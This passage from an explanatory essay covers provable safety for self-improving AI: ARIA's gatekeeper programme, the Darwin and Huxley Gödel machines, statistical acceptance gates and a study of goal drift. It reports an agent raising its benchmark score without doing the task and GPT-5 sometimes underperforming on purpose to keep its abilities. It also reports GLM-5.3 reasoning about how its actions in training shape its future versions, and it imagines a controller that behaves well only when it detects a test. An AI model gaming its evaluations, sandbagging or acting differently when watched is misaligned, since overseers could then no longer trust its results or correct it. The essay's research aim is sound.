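| 10⁻⁶ | 0.1% | 63% | Practically certain |
| 10⁻⁸ | 0.001% | 1% | Practically certain |
| 10⁻¹¹ | 0.000001% | 0.001% | 1% |

The reservoir's AI makes one decision an hour, so it takes 114 years to make a million decisions, while an AI that makes a thousand decisions a second takes 17 minutes. To keep the faster AI's total risk at 1% for a century, the risk per decision would have to be about 3 × 10⁻¹⁵.

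The limit of 10⁻⁸ is enough even though the failures may not be independent, because the chance that at least one of several events happens is never more than the sum of their chances. Dependence can also make the total risk much smaller. If all the failures have a single cause, such as a false equation that has a one-in-a-million chance of being in the model, the total risk is one in a million no matter how many decisions follow.

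It is harder to know that ε is so small. Twenty years of hourly records contain about 175,000 readings. If none of them is above 600, and if the hours were independent, the engineers could say with 95% confidence only that the chance of exceeding 600 is below about 1.7 × 10⁻⁵ an hour. That bound is 17 times the figure in their model. They would need 34,000 years of records to support 10⁻⁸ in the same way. Hydrologists can extrapolate from smaller floods, but doing so adds another assumption.

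Approving the AI for one year at a time makes each proof easier and gives people a chance to correct the model, but the risk still accumulates. If each yearly approval carries a 1% risk, the total risk over a century is again 63%.

### ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme

The largest attempt to put the framework into practice is Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme run by the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which the British government funds. David Dalrymple designed the programme, which has run since mid-2024 and is due to end in late 2027. ARIA (2024) described the aim as building a "gatekeeper" AI that would keep other AI agents within agreed limits in a particular application, such as balancing an electricity grid or planning clinical trials.

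The programme originally had three parts. The first would build a language and software for world models, specifications and proofs, the second would train AI to use them, and the third would apply the results. Nine teams across the country would work on the applications, according to the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (April 2025).

ARIA dropped the training part in November 2025, shortly before applications for its main phase were due. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained that every frontier model of the past year had been more capable than he expected. He thought most of the abilities the programme meant to develop would soon arrive anyway, and that he would probably have selected no team. ARIA moved the £18 million set aside for this work to the software tools. Dalrymple had in mind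 a formally verified firewall for power grids, water systems and air traffic control as a first demonstration.

ARIA then cancelled the second phase of the applications in physical systems and turned to cybersecurity. On its programme page, *Safeguarded AI*, ARIA explains that it had planned to show that people could use powerful AI through a verified gatekeeper at much less risk than through an ordinary chat service. The plan assumed that the most dangerous models might not become openly available, which ARIA now considers false. This problem affects any gatekeeper, because it can't protect the public from a model that anyone can run without it.

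Dalrymple has since become an adviser to the programme, and Ammann has taken over as director. In May 2026 Ammann set out the revised plan in *Safeguarded AI*. It aims to make society more resilient by having large numbers of AI agents produce verified software and, later, verified control systems. It no longer depends on governments agreeing in time to require gatekeepers. The tools are to include *neural certificates*, which do the same job as the sum B at the reservoir. When a system is too complicated for people to find a suitable function by hand, a neural network learns one and a small trusted program checks it.

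The results so far are mostly groundwork, and are still far from an AI that controls a physical system under a proven bound on harm. ARIA highlights a team that interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains, built mathematical models of those chains, and is now developing tools with industrial partners.

Dickson had also asked how anyone could tell whether a proof describes the machine in front of them. Ammann lists this among the programme's unsolved problems. Another is how far people can rely on AI agents to help with the modelling, which depends on how well aligned those agents already are.

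## The Darwin Gödel Machine: tests in place of proofs

Safeguarded AI is still at an early stage, but programs that rewrite their own code already exist, and they rely on tests. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) introduced the best known of them in *Darwin Gödel Machine*. They took the idea of a self-rewriting program from Schmidhuber but dropped the requirement for proofs, because they consider it impossible in practice to prove that most changes to an AI are beneficial. For example, a new testing tool may help one coding agent and confuse another, depending on the underlying model's training.

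### An archive of variants

The machine is a *coding agent*, which consists of a language model and a program that gives the model instructions and tools for reading, writing and running code. The language model never changes. The program around it does, and since that program is itself code, improving it is one more coding task. A round goes like this:

1. The machine picks a parent from an archive of earlier versions. It favours versions with high scores and few offspring, but every version in the archive has some chance.
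2. The parent studies the logs of its own test results, proposes a new feature and writes it into a copy of its code.
3. The new version attempts a set of programming tasks.
4. If it runs and can still edit code, it joins the archive, even if it scored worse than its parent.

In one run, performance along the lineage that led to the best agent dropped in rounds 4 and 56 before later versions beat all the earlier ones. Such drops are acceptable in a search, where nobody has to use the intermediate versions, but not in a program that runs the reservoir while it changes itself.

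Over 80 rounds, which took about two weeks, the machine raised its score from 20% to 50% on SWE-bench, a set of tasks in existing Python projects. On Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, its score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The machine did worse without the archive or when the first version did all the rewriting. Much of the gain carried over to a newer language model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which scored 59.5% with the best agent's code and 19% with the original code.

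The Polyglot result also shows how selection inflates a score, as it would in GOLEM. On the 50 tasks that guided the search, the first version scored 14% and the best agent scored 38%. On the full benchmark, the gain was nearly a third smaller.

The machine can't change the benchmark, the archive or the way it picks parents, so these parts do the job of GOLEM's fixed evaluator. They keep the standard of selection constant, but that standard is a score on programming tasks. Zhang and colleagues reported that one agent raised its score without doing the task the score was supposed to measure. They ran the agents in isolated environments and found no harmful behaviour, but they warn that repeated self-modification could worsen misalignment if a benchmark leaves out safety. One remedy they suggest is an unchangeable component that can evaluate and halt the rest of the system, the kind of barrier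 Goertzel had come to distrust.

### Stronger successors

The Huxley-Gödel Machine, which Wang and colleagues introduced later in 2025, picks each parent by the combined results of that agent and its descendants. Suppose agent A solved 30 of 60 tasks but its descendants solved only 20 of 200, while agent B solved 25 of 60 and its descendants 120 of 200. The Darwin machine would tend to pick A. The Huxley machine compares 50 successes in 260 attempts with 145 in 260 and will almost always pick B. According to *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026), Wang and colleagues proved that, under certain assumptions, a machine that had the true value of this combined measure could simulate a Gödel machine. A real machine can only estimate that value from existing descendants. *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget* (2026) reports that the Huxley machine scored 56.7% on 60 SWE-bench tasks.

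The Mendel Gödel Machine (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) went much further. It kept the Huxley machine's search but gave each parent more to learn from. A parent can compare its attempts at several tasks, or compare its failure at one task with an attempt at the same task by an agent from another family. With a small open model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, the Polyglot score rose from 50.8% to 93.3%. The same code reached 96.9% with a larger model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

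Self-improving systems differ in how fixed their tests are. AIDE² keeps a rewrite only after an evaluation that the agent can't see. The Red Queen Gödel Machine, as *Self Improvement via Fast Tree-search* (2026) describes it, adds a reviewer that judges the coder's work before the full benchmark is run, and the reviewer evolves along with the coder. If the reviewer's judgment were final, nothing would stop the two from drifting away from the initial goal together.

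### A gate with a limited chance of error

None of these machines comes with a bound on how often it adopts a harmful change. Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *SGM*, proposed a *Statistical Gödel Machine* that does. It doesn't generate changes itself. It is a gate that can stand behind any program that proposes them, and it works as follows:

1. The gate runs the present version and the proposed one in pairs under the same random conditions, and records the difference in score for each pair.
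2. A first screening uses a few short runs. Proposals that look promising go on to a confirmation test with more and longer runs under fresh random conditions.
3. The gate calculates a lower confidence bound on the true average improvement, and accepts the change only if that bound is above zero.

One version of the test uses Hoeffding's inequality. If each difference lies between a and b, and the average over n independent pairs is μ̂, the bound for round t is

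$$\mathrm{LCB} = \hat\mu-(b-a)\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta_t)}{2n}}$$

The true average lies below this bound with probability at most δ_t, so the chance of accepting a harmful change in round t is also at most δ_t.

To keep this risk from accumulating, the Statistical Gödel Machine sets a total budget δ for all B rounds and divides it up:

$$\delta_t=\frac{\delta}{t\,H_B},\qquad H_B = 1+\frac12+\frac13+\dots+\frac1B$$

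The shares add up to δ, so the probability that the gate accepts even one harmful change over the B rounds is at most δ.

Suppose the reservoir's engineers allow ten rounds and a total risk of 10%. They replay recorded days in a simulation with the old and the new controller and score each day from 0 to 1, so a difference lies between −1 and 1. H₁₀ is about 2.93. If the new controller scores 0.05 better on average, the gate needs this many days to accept it:

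| Round | Allowed chance of error | Days needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.41% | 2,702 |
| 2 | 1.71% | 3,257 |
| 5 | 0.68% | 3,990 |
| 10 | 0.34% | 4,544 |

Twenty years of records contain about 7,300 days, enough for any one of these tests. Testing for an average gain of 0.02 would take 16,900 days in the first round alone. The days would also have to be independent, but the weather on one day is related to the weather on the next.

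Wu and colleagues recommend dividing the budget across confirmation tests instead of rounds, so that proposals that fail screening use none of it. When they added an artificial gain of four points to the proposals at the confirmation stage, this rule accepted a change at the first confirmation. The round-based schedule rejected four such proposals because its first confirmation came only in round 3, when less of the budget was available.

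For an unlimited number of tests, a revised version of the paper allows test k an error chance of δ/(k(k + 1)), and these chances add up to δ. If δ is 10%, the millionth test may have an error chance of only about 10⁻¹³. It still needs only about 24,000 days to certify a gain of 0.05, ten times as many as the first test, because the number of days grows with the logarithm of the inverse of the test's allowed error chance.

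### What the bound covers

If the score faithfully measures the original goal, this result comes close to the theorem Goertzel asked for. With probability at least 1 − δ, every version the gate installs does at least as well by that goal, on average, as the first version did. The engineers can prove this before the system runs because it is a theorem about the gate, although each change can be tested only after it is proposed.

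But the theorem is about average scores. A controller that breaks the dam on one day in 10,000 loses at most 0.0001 from its average, and a gain of 0.05 on the other days more than makes up for that. The engineers could give a broken dam a score of −1,000, but the differences would then range over an interval a thousand times as wide, and the number of days needed grows with the square of that width. A test of 2,702 days would become one of 2.7 billion. So the method can handle a million changes with a fairly short test, but would need a far longer one to account for a single kind of rare catastrophe.

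It also covers only the conditions the engineers sample, which may not include a water level above nine metres. And the gate can't detect that a score leaves something out, such as the survival of the fish.

### The experiments, and their revision

Wu and colleagues tried the gate on changes to the settings of learning and search programs. These were the main confirmation tests in the 2025 paper:

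| Task | Proposed change | Pairs | Average score, old and new | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying images (CIFAR-10) | Smaller training batches | 25–30 | 85.5%, 87.9% | Accept |
| Classifying images (CIFAR-100) | Two training settings | 30 | 56.1%, 61.6% | Accept |
| Classifying images (ImageNet-100) | Different mixing of training images | 12 | 76.7%, 72.6% | Reject |
| Balancing a pole | Eight sets of training settings | 19 each | 493, 448 (of 500) | Reject all |
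| Landing a simulated spacecraft | Different training settings | 19 | −480, 34 | Accept |
| Finding the minimum of a function (lower is better) | A different search setting | 100 | 21.41, 20.86 | Accept |

The ImageNet-100 case is the best argument for a second test. The change looked 2.9 points better in the four-pair screening but turned out to be four points worse.

In the revised version, Wu and colleagues weaken their claims for three of the four acceptances. They no longer count the CIFAR-10 and spacecraft results as certified, because the bounds they had plotted were below zero, and they put the paired gain on CIFAR-100 at 1.5 points instead of 5.5. Thirty pairs of training runs were too few to certify the CIFAR-10 gain of 2.35 points. A difference in accuracy can in principle lie anywhere between −100 and 100 points, so with 30 pairs and a 10% chance of error, the formula gives a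 margin of 39 points. Certifying a gain of 2.35 points would take more than 8,000 pairs.

That gain is probably still real. Accuracy varied by less than a point between runs, so the gain would easily pass an ordinary significance test, which assumes that extreme results are very rare. Hoeffding's bound does not make that assumption, so it requires more runs.

By default, the 2025 paper used a different test, which can stop early. It works like a series of bets that the change is an improvement, starting with a capital of 1. The capital grows after each pair that favours the new version and shrinks after each pair that favours the old one. If the change doesn't help, the capital can't grow on average, and the chance that it ever reaches 1/δ is at most δ. With δ = 0.1, the gate accepts the change when the capital reaches 10. But as written, the 2025 algorithm carries the capital over to the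 next candidate. If a good change takes it to 25, a harmful one that halves it to 12.5 would still pass. The revised version starts every test at 1.

The revised version also measures the drawbacks of caution in a simulation where the effect of each change is known. Each of 2,000 runs had 40 rounds, and a tenth or more of the proposals were harmful. With a separate 5% error limit for each test, 3.95% of the runs accepted at least one change that was not an improvement. With a shared error budget of 5% for the whole run, this fell to 0.15%. Nearly all the errors that the budget prevented were changes with no effect, and the number of runs that accepted a harmful change fell only from one to zero. When the largest possible gains were small, the budget also cut the number of real improvements per run from 1.3 to 0.3.

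Confirmation itself made a much bigger difference. In another simulation, where the program adjusted a method of numerical integration, 76.5% of the runs that relied on screening alone adopted a harmful change, while none of the runs with either form of confirmation did.

Wu and colleagues prove a limit on how long such a gate can keep improving a system. If each test may use only a fixed number of yes-or-no observations and the error allowed across all tests has a finite total, the gate will almost certainly accept only finitely many changes, even if good proposals never run out. The 2026 paper on information-theoretic limits had required a finite total risk and an infinite total chance of accepting improvements. Such a gate can't meet both conditions unless its tests use more and more observations.

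In *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees*, Gao, Qi and Cui (2026) consider this type of control too conservative. Their gate, TRUST, limits the expected *proportion* of accepted changes that cause an unacceptable loss. In experiments with two language models on three sets of question-answering and programming tasks, an average of 45.59% of the changes accepted were wrong when a gate accepted every apparent improvement, compared with 2.78% for TRUST. TRUST also ended with higher scores than the stricter statistical gates. TRUST reuses the same test questions from round to round, which can make later proposals look better than they are. Gao and colleagues correct for this, but their theorem assumes that the correction is large enough.

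For an agent that answers quiz questions, keeping the proportion of bad changes small is a sensible target, because a later change can repair the damage. But if a change alters an agent's goal, the new version may have no reason to change it back. Wu and colleagues similarly chose the stricter standard because one harmful change can degrade a system permanently. TRUST also lets the engineers tolerate small losses, and a hundred losses of 0.01 could reduce a score from 1 to 0.

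### Measuring whether agents keep an assigned goal

The gates measure performance, which can fall for many reasons besides a change of goal. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report: Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents*, tried to measure the goal more directly. They told a language model to manage a simulated stock portfolio and either maximise profits or minimise the carbon emissions of the companies it invested in. Over 30 simulated quarters, the model received news articles and emails that favoured the other goal, such as complaints from stakeholders about the fund's direction or an article praising a competitor's success. No message told the model to change its goal.

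The stocks fell into two groups, one for each goal, so every purchase showed which goal the model was serving. Let φ_b be the share of the budget that the model puts into stocks that fit its assigned goal when nobody applies pressure, and φ_e the share under pressure. The drift score is

$$GD=\max(0,\;\varphi_b-\varphi_e)$$

A model that invests 80% according to its goal without pressure and 60% under pressure scores 0.2. Even a perfectly steady agent would score slightly above zero, because the formula counts random shortfalls but ignores random excesses.

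The measured drift was far too large for that to explain. With a plain statement of the goal, the four models had drift scores between 0.51 and 0.93 when their goal was to maximise profits, and between 0.25 and 0.37 when it was to minimise emissions. A more forceful instruction, which called the goal the model's "one and only goal", reduced drift in every case. With it, the best agent, based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, stuck to its goal almost perfectly for more than 100,000 tokens.

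In another experiment, the models had to pursue profits to raise money and then return to cutting emissions. The longer they had pursued profits, the more they tended to keep doing so. They also failed to sell stocks that no longer fitted the goal. Arike and colleagues found that goal drift correlated with a growing tendency to continue patterns from earlier in the text.

All four models date from 2024, so the scores are a poor guide to today's agents. But the experiment shows a gap in any proof that covers only self-modification. Nobody changed the models' parameters, and the original instruction stayed in place unchanged throughout, so a theorem that the stored goal never changes would have been true of every agent in the study.

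### Models that reason about their own training

Some models now act to protect what they need for a goal, as Omohundro predicted. In 2025, Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, reported in *Apollo’s GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI’s system card)* that GPT-5 sometimes deliberately did badly on a test so that nobody would remove abilities it needed for a long-term goal.

In October 2026, two of its researchers described a subtler case in *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior* (Højmark and Newman, 2026). They had been reading the reasoning that GLM-5.3, a Chinese open model, wrote during routine tests. Occasionally the model considered that developers might train future versions on its present answers. It reasoned, for instance, that a misaligned action now could make similar actions more likely later, and took this into account when deciding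 what to do. The tests didn't mention training or future models, and the researchers hadn't tried to prompt such reasoning. Their best guess is that this grew out of reasoning about tests and rewards during reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model receives rewards for successful answers.

In these examples, GLM-5.3 seemed to believe that it was protecting goals its developers wanted. Someone trying to prove goal preservation would want such a model if its goal were right from the start. But a model in training may begin to protect its goal before the developers have finished shaping it, and then preserve whatever goal it has at that moment. Højmark and Newman warn that a misaligned model could use the same reasoning to behave well during training, avoid correction, and pursue its own goal afterwards. They want researchers to look for this reasoning throughout training,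 not only in the finished model.

Observations like these can partly replace a proof. They can refute a claim that a system keeps its goal, and they can support assumptions that nobody knows how to derive, such as how often an agent gives in to pressure. They can also be used for goals that people can recognise in behaviour but can't define formally. But nobody can observe a successor that doesn't exist yet, so someone has to test each new version before it takes over.

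The Statistical Gödel Machine fits this role well, but its theorem assumes that the system behaves the same way in tests as in use. OpenAI has found that, late in reinforcement learning, a model's reasoning about its situation can become so elaborate that researchers struggle to tell whether it thinks it is being tested. If a controller at the reservoir could distinguish a replayed day from a live one, it could run the gates perfectly in every simulation and still flood the valley. Engineers who tested it on 24,000 days instead of 2,702 would be more confident in it, but the valley would be no safer.
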